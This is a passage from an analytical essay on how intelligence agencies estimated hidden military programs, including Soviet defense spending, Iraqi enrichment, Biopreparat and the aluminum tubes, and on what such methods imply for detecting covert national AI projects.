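Real estimates had the same feature. *Mr. R. Helms' briefing notes on Soviet defense spending and economic policy* (Helms, 1967), by the CIA's director, put that year's Soviet military and space spending at 20.4 billion rubles, or about $56 billion, which is $2.75 for each ruble. Helms priced the year's largest investment, the deployment of intercontinental missiles, at 1.9 billion rubles or $3.5 billion, only $1.84 for each ruble. The missile ratio was lower because advanced weapons were expensive by Soviet standards, while conscripts were very cheap.

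### The 1976 revision

By the mid-1970s the ruble estimates looked suspiciously low. The CIA's *The Economic Impact of Soviet Military Spending* describes a puzzle known as the "GNP paradox". The Soviet economy was about half the size of the American one, and its military programs were at least as large, so defense should have taken a much bigger share of Soviet output. Yet the estimated shares were similar. A guess in a 1975 Pentagon memo put the true Soviet share between 10 and 20%.

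In May 1976 the CIA published a major revision, which Noren summarizes. The spending figures are in constant 1970 prices:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Spending in 1970, billion rubles | 29 | 40–50 |
| Spending in 1975, billion rubles | 34 | 55–60 |
| Growth per year | 3% | 4–5% |
| Share of GNP | less than 8% | 11–13% |

The correction raised the CIA's estimate of Soviet military spending for 1975 by 62 to 76%. This was less than the doubling critics described, but it was still a large change to a figure that Congress and the Pentagon had been using.

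The agency attributed the change to "an unusually large body of new information", mostly about Soviet prices. According to Harrison, defectors and other intelligence sources gave the West several figures for total Soviet military spending, including one of 50 billion rubles for 1970. The CIA maintained that it had already been updating its prices and would have raised its estimate without that figure, but its critics didn't believe this.

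About 90% of the increase came from a new understanding of ruble prices and costs, and little came from larger programs. The revision added roughly 23 billion rubles for 1975, so by that split about 2 billion had other causes. The analysts had counted the weapons reasonably well but had assumed that Soviet factories made them much more cheaply than they did. The CIA therefore did not change its view of the size and strength of Soviet forces, and barely changed its dollar estimates, but it now thought those forces were a much heavier burden on the Soviet economy.

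This was hard to explain in Washington. In 1974 the CIA's director had told Congress that weapons and military construction made up about 20% of Soviet defense spending in 1972. After the revision, the agency put their share at about 40% since 1970. Noren reports that a senior Pentagon official spoke of growing distrust, and that a Senate staff member listed the sudden shift among senators' main complaints. Confidence fell while better technical intelligence was making weapons counts more accurate.

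### Too low or too high?

The dispute lasted until the end of the Cold War, partly because outsiders could not check the CIA's estimates. Becker (1980), in *CIA estimates of Soviet military expenditure*, blames Soviet secrecy, the agency's reluctance to reveal its sources and methods, and the estimates' influence on American military budgets.

William Lee, a former CIA employee, and the economist Steven Rosefielde argued that the agency was still understating the Soviet buildup. One objection was that any list of building blocks leaves something out, so the total is only a minimum. They also objected to how the CIA handled price increases. When a new missile costs twice as much as the old one, analysts have to decide how much of the difference is inflation and how much is a better missile. Lee and Rosefielde thought the CIA attributed too much to inflation and so missed much of the real growth.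 Rosefielde concluded that the Soviet Union had substantially overtaken the United States in military capability by the 1980s.

Lee instead started with the output of the Soviet machinery industry, subtracted what went to civilian users, and treated the remainder as weapons. Small errors in either figure become proportionally larger in the remainder, as with the electricity estimates for the Urals. But the method exploited a real vulnerability. Harrison cites a 1937 Soviet document showing that officials already knew that publishing too much about heavy industry could reveal how many weapons they were buying.

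Despite their hostility, Lee and the CIA arrived at similar ruble totals. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked independently, because both knew of the 50-billion figure. Rosefielde also accused the agency of quietly adjusting its estimates to fit reality. The CIA replied that its results, though uneven in reliability, agreed with other sources and that other intelligence services accepted them.

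Other critics thought the estimates made the Soviet Union look too strong. The economist Franklyn Holzman objected to the dollar comparisons, which priced millions of Soviet conscripts as if they were American volunteers. Measuring in dollars did make Soviet military programs look larger. The CIA later calculated that from 1973 to 1987 they were 21% larger than American ones in dollars but only 7% larger in rubles. Even the ruble figure was an indirect estimate, because the agency did not know what American weapons would have cost to make in a Soviet factory.

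Comparing only the two superpowers also left out their allies. *Why US Is Split on Soviet Defense Budget* quotes a critic who said that the United States and its allies had outspent the Soviet side in each of the previous 15 years. Many Soviet troops were also guarding the border with China. The CIA itself later estimated that from 1976 to 1986, NATO's programs cost 15% more than those of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance.

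The CIA's clearest mistake was about the trend. Soviet weapons purchases stopped growing in about 1975, but the agency went on reporting that total military spending was rising by 4 to 5% a year. In 1981, a study that drew on more than 40 research projects concluded that spending would have to keep rising to pay for everything under way. Analysts had spent years expecting the old trend to continue, and the building-block method revealed the plateau only when they looked again in 1982. The agency announced it in 1983. Noren recalls strong resistance from senior officials at the CIA and the Pentagon, since President Reagan's own military buildup was gathering speed.

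In the late 1980s the House intelligence committee asked a group of outside economists to review the CIA's work. The economists praised its reports on Soviet economic growth but found that its estimates of military spending relied on little data and questionable methods. They also called the dollar comparisons misleading.

Firth and Noren (1998) gave a more favorable verdict in *Soviet defense spending*, a history of the estimates. They argued that without the CIA's figures, Washington would have been more alarmed and would have spent much more on defense. They had worked on the estimates themselves, so they had a reputation to defend. But their argument is plausible, because some rival calculations showed Soviet spending growing by more than 10% a year.

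### After the Soviet records opened

In 1989, under Mikhail Gorbachev's policy of openness, the Soviet government published a much larger defense budget. Former officials later gave figures for earlier years on the same basis. Harrison compares them with the Western estimates for 1980:

| Source of the estimate | Billion rubles | Share of GNP |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency | 96–107 | 15.5–17.3% |
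| William Lee | 93–106 | 15.0–17.1% |
| CIA | 94 | 15.2% |
| Dmitri Steinberg, who reconstructed the Soviet national accounts | 81 | 13.1% |
| Soviet budget, on the basis disclosed in 1989 | 49 | 7.9% |
| Stockholm International Peace Research Institute | 49 | 7.9% |
| Soviet budget, as published at the time | 17 | 2.8% |

If the disclosed budget was right, the CIA's figure was almost twice the true amount, and the burden it had estimated before its 1976 revision was about right. But the disclosed budget probably understated the real cost of defense, because it recorded weapons at the prices the military paid, which state subsidies to arms factories and their suppliers kept artificially low. In 1988 the military paid 34 billion rubles for weapons and equipment that, by Steinberg's figures, really cost 79 billion.

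Weapons and equipment made up about 46% of the budget disclosed for 1989. If that share and the subsidy rate were the same in 1980, a rough calculation that adds the subsidies raises the 1980 total from 49 billion rubles to about 78 billion, or 12.6% of GNP. That would close nearly two-thirds of the gap with the CIA's estimate, assuming the CIA's prices were close to full cost.

Other evidence suggests that spending was even higher. Gorbachev wrote that when he took power he found that military spending was 20% of GNP, but he never explained the figure's source. An economist received a photocopy of an apparently secret Soviet report that put spending in 1980 at 166 billion rubles, far above even the most hawkish Western estimate. Harrison suspects that whoever wrote it calculated the amounts from rough percentages, because the main categories are exactly 40, 25, 10 and 10% of the total. He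 gave the document 21 points out of 40 for authenticity.

The archives may never settle the matter. One military source said that only four men in the Soviet leadership knew the true scale of military funding. Even they would have seen totals in subsidized prices, which did not reflect what the country gave up to produce its weapons.

The military share of GNP also depends on the size of the economy, which the CIA probably overestimated. It put Soviet GNP at 55% of the American level in 1983 and called this an upper bound, because it had not fully allowed for the poor quality of Soviet goods. Noren thinks realistic corrections would not have lowered a ratio of 50% to less than 40%. Charles Wolf, an economist at RAND, thought Soviet GNP was at most 30% of the American level. If the estimate of military spending stays the same while the estimate of GNP falls from 50% to 30% of America's, a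 military burden of 15% becomes 25%, close to Wolf's own estimate. At Noren's lower limit of 40%, the burden becomes 19%.

The National Interest's *The CIA Vindicated* accuses the agency of "false precision" for trying to decide whether the Soviet economy was growing by 2 or 2.5% a year. Some of the output in those figures was shoddy goods that nobody bought. Still, the CIA had correctly reported the long slowdown. There was much more disagreement about the level than about the direction, and the same is true of military spending once the agency had recognized the plateau.

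### Research without countable results

The building-block method was good at estimating the scale of programs that produced visible hardware. It could not reveal unknown programs, because analysts had to know about a weapon before they could price it. The CIA also warned that "costs are not a measure of military capability."

Research was harder to estimate than hardware. Satellites could photograph a missile only after most of the research behind it was finished. For work still in the laboratory, analysts had sparse Soviet budget figures that they could not take at face value. The CIA's *Estimated Soviet Defense Spending in Rubles* attributes about 20% of military spending between 1970 and 1976 to research, development and testing, close to the 18.5% share in the Soviet budget disclosed for 1989. But the CIA and Soviet totals were so far apart that, for 1980, these shares would mean about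 19 billion rubles by the CIA's estimate and 9 billion by the Soviet one.

Even a correct total would not have shown what the scientists were working on. The accounts gave no sign of the large Soviet biological weapons program, for example.

An analyst could use the building-block method to estimate the scale of a covert AI program by counting its chips, buildings and power equipment and pricing each. Epoch AI made this kind of calculation when it estimated that the 946 MW stage of Colossus 2 cost $35.8 billion. Nvidia's chips have market prices, so the main difficulty is counting them. If a state made its own chips, the analyst could count every one correctly and still misjudge the burden on the economy, as the CIA misjudged the burden of Soviet military spending before 1976.

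Research salaries would be a small part of the total. Suppose a program the size of Colossus 2 employed 2,000 researchers at $1 million a year each. Their pay for a year would be $2 billion, about 5% of the combined cost. An analyst who missed all of them would still have a good estimate of the program's spending, but would have overlooked the people who may determine whether it reaches the frontier. As AI systems take over more of the research, some of this cost will move from salaries to computing, which is easier to count.

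## Two missed weapons programs and a false alarm

The CIA knew that the Soviet Union had enrichment plants and an army before it tried to measure them. Judging whether a program exists at all is harder. In the 1980s Western agencies missed Iraq's largest uranium enrichment project and greatly underestimated the Soviet biological weapons program. In 2002 American agencies wrongly reported that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons program, which had ended in 1991.

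### Iraq's enrichment plants

Iraqi officials said they began enriching uranium in secret because Israel had bombed their Osirak reactor in 1981. Davis and Kay, who inspected Iraqi sites after the 1991 Gulf War, estimate in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992) that the whole nuclear effort, including centrifuges and bomb design, cost $5 to 10 billion over ten years and employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers. The program centered on electromagnetic separation, which uses large magnets to separate uranium-235 from uranium-238. Iraq was building a plant for this at Tarmiya, near Baghdad, at an estimated cost of $2 to 3 billion, and a copy at Ash Sharqat in the north.

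Foreigners saw many pieces of the project. A Yugoslav company built Tarmiya to Iraqi designs. A European foundry cast iron for the magnets to fill an order from Iraq's state electricity company. Most of the other equipment for the separators was ordinary laboratory hardware that needed no export license. Davis and Kay leave open whether the quantities should have made anyone suspicious.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly visited Tuwaitha, the research site where Iraqi engineers developed the separators. But they checked only the nuclear material that Iraq had declared. The IAEA could demand a special inspection but had never done so anywhere, and no government had asked it for one in Iraq. It also had a policy of refusing information from intelligence agencies.

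For its centrifuge work, Iraq bought machines with special fittings that, according to a later UN inspection report, left little doubt about what the machines were for. The report concluded that some manufacturers might not have known who the final customer was, but that the middlemen certainly did. People outside Iraq who were making money from the sales therefore had evidence of their purpose.

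Analysts didn't connect the evidence partly because they weren't looking for electromagnetic separation. American engineers had serious problems with it during the Manhattan Project, and experts had long considered it unpromising. They didn't account for how much modern electronics could improve a machine from the 1940s. Even after inspectors began to find the evidence, some experts struggled to believe that Iraq had invested so heavily in the method.

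The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of an official American review published in 2005, describes the last estimate before the war. In November 1990, US agencies judged that Iraq probably wouldn't have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a formal, coordinated program. Davis and Kay thought that Tarmiya had put Iraq only 18 to 30 months away from having enough material for a bomb. Their estimate may be too short, since only 8 of the 70 planned separators were running and at least one of those was far below its intended performance. Either way, the agencies reasoned poorly when they treated their failure to find a program as evidence that Iraq was far from a bomb. As in the base-rate example, finding nothing is weak evidence when the detection rate is low.

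During the war, analysts identified Tarmiya as a possible centrifuge plant or missile factory. An American plane diverted from another mission hit its largest building with a few rockets, and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out. American planners concluded that the site was important. Bombers destroyed it and Ash Sharqat, which had identical buildings, although the planners still didn't know what either site was for.

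### What the inspectors found

Iraq accepted inspections as a condition of the ceasefire. The first nuclear team left Vienna for Baghdad on May 14, 1991, according to the IAEA. At Tarmiya it ruled out both wartime guesses. The site had its own 175 MW substation, with more than a hundred large transformers next to the main hall. This equipment and the building's layout suggested electromagnetic separation. Unlike the power lines in the Urals, Tarmiya's electrical equipment helped reveal what the plant was for, because inspectors inside the building could see where the power went.

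While the team was in the country, an Iraqi defector claimed to have worked as an electrical engineer on a huge electromagnetic project. This testimony made the puzzle much easier to solve. On June 28 inspectors arrived without warning at a military compound near Fallujah. Guards refused to let them search it but let some climb a water tower, where they saw about 100 trucks leaving from the back. Other inspectors drove around the compound and photographed the convoy while Iraqi security men shot at them. Nine days later Iraq declared its enrichment program.

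Iraq still denied wanting a bomb. In September, inspectors searched two buildings in Baghdad and found reports on weapon design, then the program's purchasing and staff records. The records were across the street from hotels where inspection teams had been staying for months. Iraqi forces held the inspectors in a parking lot for four days, but they eventually obtained about 70,000 pages.

Before the war, analysts lacked some of the data because they had no informant who could connect the purchases with the buildings. But they had also seen Tarmiya and misjudged its purpose. The defector and the convoy photographs later established what the plant was for, and the documents showed how Iraq intended to use the uranium.

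### Biopreparat and its civilian cover

The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and, within two years, set up Biopreparat, a large organization to develop them. Biopreparat was officially a civilian enterprise, and many of its sites did make medicines and veterinary products.

Estimates of Biopreparat's size differ. Christopher Davis, in *Nuclear blindness* (1999), counts 52 sites and at least 50,000 employees at its height, and reports that civilian work was never much more than 15% of the activity at any site. Smithson, in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (2025), counts just under 40 facilities, with roughly 30,000 staff working on weapons, and puts the whole Soviet program, including military and agricultural institutes, at about 65,000 people. Some of the difference probably comes from how weapons workers are defined, since Davis's total includes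 workshops, garages and cover operations.

Nobody outside Russia can check these numbers against official records. Zilinskas (2016) notes in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that all Soviet documents on the program from that time remain classified, and that outsiders know about it from scientists and administrators who worked for Biopreparat. Smithson relies heavily on one of them, Ken Alibek, a former deputy director. American agencies thought Alibek exaggerated how much the program could produce, but later visits to the factories revealed an astonishing capacity.

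The program was too cheap to stand out in estimates of military spending. Davis puts the cost of its first 15 years at 1.5 billion rubles or more, or about 100 million a year. That is roughly 0.1% of the CIA's estimate of Soviet military spending in 1980. Davis's figure may well be too low, because it works out to only 2,000 rubles a year for each of 50,000 employees, including buildings and equipment. But even ten times that amount would have been about 1% of the total, far less than the gap between rival estimates of it.

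Satellites were not much better. Smithson points out that biological weapons sites have few distinctive features on the outside, and that even the equipment inside looks much like a vaccine factory's.

### Suspicion without scale

Western agencies suspected a large program, but they were slow to do so. In 1969 the CIA believed that the Soviet military was skeptical of biological weapons. According to Davis, Western governments closed intelligence desks after the 1972 treaty and lost the specialists who would have recognized a program.

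In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed dozens of people in the city of Sverdlovsk. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. When press reports months later suggested an accident at a weapons site, American analysts went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from that spring, now knowing what to look for. As the National Security Archive recounts, they found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military compound.

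By the mid-1980s, analysts understood the Soviet program fairly well. The CIA's *Soviet Program for Development of New BCW Agents* (1985), an assessment shared by several agencies, described secret research institutes across the country and civilian factories that could switch to making biological weapons within weeks. It judged that the newest agents were not yet available in large quantities. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* (1986) publicly accused Moscow of breaking the treaty, but the production sites it described belonged to the Defense Ministry. It was right about the cause of the Sverdlovsk outbreak but repeated reports of hundreds of deaths, several times more than later research supports. It also acknowledged that peaceful and military research on diseases were "virtually indistinguishable".

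The biggest gap in the agencies' knowledge was the scale of the Soviet program. In late October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, asked for asylum at the British embassy in Paris. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed that the program was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. Most of the program's scientists knew only about their own work, so an institute director was an unusually valuable source.

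The information spread slowly. Britain quietly passed it to the United States, but President Bush did not raise the subject when he met Gorbachev that December, the National Security Archive reports. A joint British and American team first visited Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Alibek defected in 1992, and President Yeltsin admitted that year that the Soviet Union had violated the treaty, although Russian officials have since resumed denying it. The British press first named Pasechnik in January 1993, in The Spectator (1993), more than three years after his defection.

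Christopher Davis blames "nuclear blindness", the belief among Western leaders that only the size of an explosion mattered. He says government experts needed until 1989–91 to convince their governments. Davis worked in British defense intelligence, so his account is partly an expert's complaint about officials who wouldn't listen. But the 1985 assessment supports it. Analysts had worked out much of the program's structure four years before Pasechnik arrived. By then they had misread little of the evidence, but they could not count the people and institutes behind the program.

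Inspectors can also expose a weapons program hidden behind a civilian cover, as they did with Iraq's biological weapons in the 1990s. Iraq had imported 39 tons of nutrients for growing bacteria, supposedly for its health ministry. It made substantial admissions only in 1995, after UN inspectors confronted it with evidence of suspicious imports and Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamil defected. The purchase records were useful because inspectors could demand an explanation for each order.

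### The aluminum tubes

In March 2001 American agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminum alloy tubes. They got samples when a shipment was seized on its way to Iraq. The CIA concluded that the tubes were centrifuge parts and therefore that Iraq was enriching uranium again or preparing to. An Army intelligence center that specialized in conventional weapons supported the CIA by judging the tubes a poor choice for rockets.

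The Energy Department, which had the government's main nuclear experts, disagreed. Its analysts accepted that the tubes could work in a centrifuge but thought they were badly suited to it. They considered it more likely that Iraq wanted them for an 81-millimeter artillery rocket. The State Department's intelligence bureau and the IAEA reached the same conclusion. Both sides were looking at the same order:

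| Evidence | Reading as centrifuge parts | Reading as rocket parts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong alloy | Better than rockets needed | Fourteen countries used it in rockets, and Iraq had declared doing so in 1996 |
| Strict manufacturing standards | Too strict for rockets | Inexperienced engineers who copy a design often ask for more precision than they need |
| Price of up to $17.50 a tube | A high price, so a high priority | An American manufacturer quoted $19.27 for a less precise tube |
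| Size of the order | A plant with tens of thousands of centrifuges | Enough for at least 100,000 centrifuges, more than any country secretly seeking a bomb had ever run |
| Iraq's statement that the tubes were for rockets | A cover story | Consistent with what it had told inspectors in 1996 |

The Institute for Science and International Security (2003) reports that the CIA inferred a large centrifuge plant from the size of the order. An order that large fits rockets better, because an army has to replace the rockets it fires.

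The strongest evidence that the tubes were for rockets was their dimensions, which exactly matched those of the rocket tubes Iraq had used in 1996. The Energy Department had published a detailed description of those rockets in August 2001, but the Army center's two main rocket analysts said they had never received it. In September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, but the agency refused because it had already decided the tubes were for centrifuges.

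CIA analysts put too much weight on the fact that the tubes could be centrifuge parts. They should have compared how likely Iraq was to order these tubes if it wanted centrifuges with how likely it was to order them if it wanted rockets. The tubes exactly matched a rocket that Iraq was known to make, which should have lowered the estimated probability of a centrifuge program, but the CIA called them "compelling evidence" of one.

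In October 2002, a joint American intelligence estimate concluded with "moderate confidence" that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons program and could have a bomb by the end of the decade. Only the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented. The Energy Department still rejected the tubes as evidence but accepted the conclusion based on other dual-use purchases, signs that Iraq was bringing its nuclear scientists back together, and a report about uranium from Niger that turned out to rest on forged documents.

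The WMD Commission found no evidence of political pressure and blamed poor analysis. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) was unconvinced, citing the commission's own remark that analysts had worked in an environment that discouraged skepticism. The Energy Department's position supports Carnegie's doubts. Its representative told the commission that the department had not wanted to deny, just before a war, that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program, a reason unrelated to the aluminum tubes.

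Inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002, four years after the previous teams left. The IAEA again concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets, and inspectors reported that they had found no evidence of a revived program, as the Arms Control Association notes. The United States and its allies still invaded in March 2003.

The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country afterward, found that Iraq had not tried to rebuild its nuclear weapons program after 1991 and that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes. It did find some oddities, such as Iraq accepting lower-quality tubes from its own factories while still trying to import better ones. The group attributed this to bureaucratic confusion and to engineers who feared their superiors. It also found that Iraq already owned 500 tons of aluminum shafts in a size better suited to centrifuges and was using them for rocket production,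 which is hard to reconcile with a centrifuge program.

The Senate Intelligence Committee in 2004 called the Army center's work a "serious lapse". The WMD Commission concluded in 2005 that analysts could have answered the technical question correctly with facts they had or could easily have obtained. The agencies misread the evidence available to them about the tubes, though they did lack data about Iraq's intentions, because the CIA had few human sources there and satellite images revealed little.

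The same estimate also shows how an informant can mislead. Nearly all its information on mobile biological weapons laboratories came from an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball, who had invented it. American officials received almost 100 reports from him through a foreign intelligence service that would not let them question him directly. Pasechnik's account was much easier to test, because British officials could question him for years and joint teams could visit the sites.

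### How expectation filled the gap

The table compares what the agencies believed about each of the four secrets with what later emerged.

| | Iraq before 1991 | Soviet biological weapons | Iraq in 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Missed a coordinated program | Suspected by the 1980s | Reported a program that had ended |
| Scale | Missed a workforce of about 27,000 | Underestimated about tenfold | Imagined a huge centrifuge plant |
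| Purpose | Mistook the main plant for a centrifuge or missile site | Suspected weapons work but couldn't separate it from civilian research | Mistook rocket parts for centrifuge parts |
| Capability | Expected a bomb in the late 1990s, probably too late | Knew of work on new agents but not how far it had gone | Expected a possible bomb by 2010, when Iraq had no active program |
| What settled it | A defector, inspectors and documents | Defectors, then Yeltsin's admission | Inspectors and the postwar search |

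In both Iraqi cases, purchases showed that Iraq was making something but not what, and analysts assumed it was what they already expected. In the 1980s Iraq bought hundreds of tons of aluminum tube for centrifuge equipment, and the purchase raised no effective alarm. Ten years later, a different order of aluminum tubes became the main evidence for a program that didn't exist.

The surprise of 1991 explains much of the change. After Iraq had hidden one secret program, analysts reasonably thought another more likely. The WMD Commission accepted that hypothesis as a starting point but found that it had hardened into a presumption. Afraid of being fooled again, analysts treated missing evidence as a sign that Iraq was hiding something. They also treated Iraq's innocent explanation for the tubes as a lie, so nothing Iraq said about them could have changed their minds. The agencies had become more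 suspicious without getting much better at distinguishing purchases for a secret program from innocent ones.

Analysts would learn even less from an order for AI chips. They could compare the tubes with a known rocket, but public and secret AI projects can use identical chips. To find out what the chips were for, analysts would need someone inside the program or, if an AI agreement allowed it, inspectors who could ask what the chips were doing.

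## Missing papers, job moves and military purchase notices

In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a nuclear physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, inferred that the West had a secret bomb program using only the absence of published physics papers. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he got hold of recent foreign journals and saw that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared. He then wrote to Stalin, recommending that Soviet scientists resume their own research and build a bomb.

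Flyorov had a personal reason to notice the gap. According to the Nuclear Museum, he and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered spontaneous fission in 1940, in which a uranium nucleus splits without anything hitting it. Other physicists would normally have hurried to repeat or dispute such a result, but the Americans published nothing about it. Igor Golovin, who worked on the Soviet bomb project, later said that "the complete lack of any American response" helped convince the Soviets that the United States was developing a bomb. JF Ptak Science Books quotes this from a book by the American physicist Herbert York.

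Flyorov was right. American physicists were still writing papers about fission but holding them back. *Physical Review* published many of them only in 1946, including those on the discovery of plutonium (APS News, 2024).

Flyorov's letter probably changed little, because Soviet spies had already reported the Western bomb work. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb geographies* that soon after the German invasion of June 1941, Soviet intelligence reported large British and American efforts to build a fission weapon. These reports made the Kremlin more interested in its own nuclear scientists, and it later chose the physicist Igor Kurchatov to lead a bomb project. Even Scientific Russia's admiring account says that the army recalled Flyorov from the front in 1943 because intelligence had confirmed the Western work.

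Flyorov was not the first to appeal to the government either. In February 1941 the scientist V.A. Maslov had urged the defense commissar to organize military research on atomic energy. Maslov's *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (1941) relied on recent research papers, most of them published abroad. A year later, Flyorov based his argument on the absence of such papers. He could infer from it that a program probably existed and what it was for, but not how big it was or how close it was to producing a bomb.

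### When silence means something

Missing papers are evidence only if an observer had good reason to expect them. If a group publishes an average of λ papers in a given period, and the papers appear independently of one another, the chance of seeing none is:

$$P(\text{no papers}) = e^{-\lambda}$$

A field that normally produces ten papers a month would by chance produce no papers in a month about once in 22,000 months. Fission was new and exciting in 1940, so a long gap in fission papers was very unlikely to be an accident. Many physicists had moved to radar and other military work because of the war, but that innocent cause would have reduced the number of papers across all of physics, not just on fission.

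Individual researchers are much harder to read. Someone who averages three papers a year has a 5% chance of publishing nothing in a given year. Suppose an analyst follows 10,000 such people, 200 of whom have joined a secret program and stopped publishing. The result depends heavily on how many of the others work for companies that don't let them publish:

| Share of the other researchers whose employers don't publish | Researchers silent for a year | Share of the silent who are in the secret program |
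|---|---|---|
| None | 688 | 29% |
| One in ten | 1,619 | 12% |
| Half | 5,344 | 4% |

The numbers in the table are invented, but leading AI companies have moved actual conditions closer to its lower rows by publishing less. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware and training method, and gave competition as one of the reasons. Competition can explain why an outsider finds no papers on how such a company trains its models, so their absence doesn't show that the company is running a covert program.

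Silence would be stronger evidence of a covert program if the laboratory used to publish. DeepSeek disclosed the computing cost of its V3 model, so an abrupt end to its technical reports would deserve attention, though it might only mean that DeepSeek had started withholding technical details as its American competitors do. A closer parallel to 1942 would be several competing laboratories ceasing to publish on the same narrow topic at the same time while still publishing on everything else. Commercial caution could also explain that pattern, but less easily.

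Analysts can also track what researchers do publish. In *China's Advanced AI Research*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) built a database of people, institutions and research in China, and a prototype "watchboard" meant to give early warning of advances toward general AI. They described the work of about 30 organizations, chosen partly for their published research and stated goals. They covered brain-inspired AI and brain-computer interfaces as well as mainstream machine learning. That breadth was sensible, since American analysts had missed Iraq's magnets partly because they thought the method was obsolete.

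A list like this is more likely to include organizations that want attention. Hannas and colleagues admit that they may have overlooked an important development "in a provincial lab or hiding in plain sight". The list also goes out of date quickly. For example, DeepSeek was founded the year after the study came out.

### Job moves

A program that publishes nothing still has to recruit. An observer could look for job advertisements, online profiles that people stop updating, and groups of specialists who leave different employers at about the same time. Such a group would be easier to notice if it came from a smaller pool, and Scher put the size of the pool anywhere between thousands and tens of millions. A secret staff of 2,000 would be 40% of a pool of 5,000, 4% of a pool of 50,000, and 0.02% of a pool of 10 million.

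The loss would be obvious only in the smallest pool. With 50,000 people, the figure closest to Scher's preferred estimate, ordinary job changes would hide much of it. If a tenth of them changed jobs each year, that would be 5,000 moves, some of them to start-ups that hadn't yet announced what they were doing. An analyst would do better to follow the few hundred people who have already carried out very large training runs, because a program would struggle to replace them and their colleagues would notice if they left.

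Profile data are also thinnest for China, where Western analysts most want them. LinkedIn, the largest professional network, closed its last service for mainland China in 2023. A government program can also assign people from the universities and companies it controls, so it has less need to advertise jobs, and the people it assigns can keep their old job titles.

A government that suddenly stops certain researchers from traveling abroad presumably thinks they know something valuable. But it might be protecting a company's trade secrets or trying to keep talent from emigrating, and it would probably apply the same rule to people at public AI companies. A new restriction on one obscure institute would be more suspicious than one on a whole industry.

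Hiring data might therefore help confirm that a suspected program exists and roughly estimate its size. On their own, they would produce many false alarms, and they provide little information about capability.

### What the Chinese military advertises for

The Chinese military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publishes some of its purchase notices online to attract bids from companies it has never worked with. To get useful bids, it has to describe what it wants. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have used these notices in a series of studies.

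In a 2021 study, CSET found 343 contracts for AI-related equipment among more than 66,000 procurement records from 2020. It put AI's share of the PLA's public contracts between April and November 2020 at about 1.9%. That implies a total of roughly 18,000 contracts, so most of the 66,000 records must have been something else. CSET thought the PLA was probably spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. Most of the 273 suppliers it identified were private technology companies founded after 2010, and only 8% were on American export-control or sanctions lists.

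The next study had a larger sample. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, collected 2,857 AI-related award notices from January 2023 to December 2024. They sorted them in three steps:

1. A keyword search picked out notices that might involve AI.
2. A second set of keywords, applied to project titles, and an OpenAI language model each judged whether the notice was about AI.
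3. Where the two disagreed, a person read the notice and decided.

Some of the title keywords were very broad, such as "data", "server" and "experiment", and the definition covered any hardware that might support AI. The team checked some of the language model's work by hand and called it accurate, but reported no error rate in its description of the method. The count of AI contracts therefore depends heavily on how AI is defined, and the increase from 343 to 2,857 cannot be read as growth. Within the newer sample, notices did rise, from 1,039 in May–December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024. McFaul and colleagues call this a 16% increase, but their counts give 20%.

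Eleven of the 15 organizations with the most contracts were state-owned companies or research institutions tied to the defense sector. But of the 338 organizations that won at least two contracts, almost three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership. Most of these companies were founded after 2010, and few are under American sanctions. McFaul and colleagues relied on what companies said about themselves, and they expect that many have indirect or hidden ties to the state.

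Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul's *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026) uses the largest set, with more than 9,000 requests for proposals from the same two years. A request describes what the military wants before it awards a contract, so it reveals more about purpose than an award notice does. The team translated the requests with a language model, read a large subset and checked the translations against the Chinese originals.

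The requests were "strikingly explicit". The PLA wanted tools to find American ships and submarines, make and detect deepfakes, and predict political unrest from news and social media. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Most requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments and prototypes.

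Both studies cover only unclassified notices, and neither could have revealed a frontier AI program from its spending. The 2,090 award notices that listed a price add up to $535.5 million over two years, an average of about $256,000 each. At Epoch AI's rate of $38 billion per gigawatt, that total would pay for a data center of about 14 MW. The Colossus 2 stage is 946 MW, so if the PLA is building anything on that scale, it must be paying for it some other way.

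The absence of such a program from the notices is very weak evidence that none exists. Probasco and colleagues also found no requests for major weapons systems, which China certainly buys. Outsiders also can't see the military's private contracts, which it offers by invitation or to a single supplier. According to McFaul and colleagues, winning a public contract can lead to these private ones.

The notices have been more useful for tracing particular kinds of hardware. Another CSET study found that the PLA was ordering AI chips designed by American companies and made in Taiwan and South Korea. Probasco and colleagues found that it was still looking for advanced American-designed chips in 2023 and 2024. By 2025 it may have been shifting to Chinese hardware. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, read several hundred military tenders from that year and told Reuters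 (2025) that more contractors were claiming to use only Chinese hardware. Reuters could not confirm the trend, and such claims are partly advertising, since the Chinese government was urging companies to buy domestic chips.

### Closing the databases

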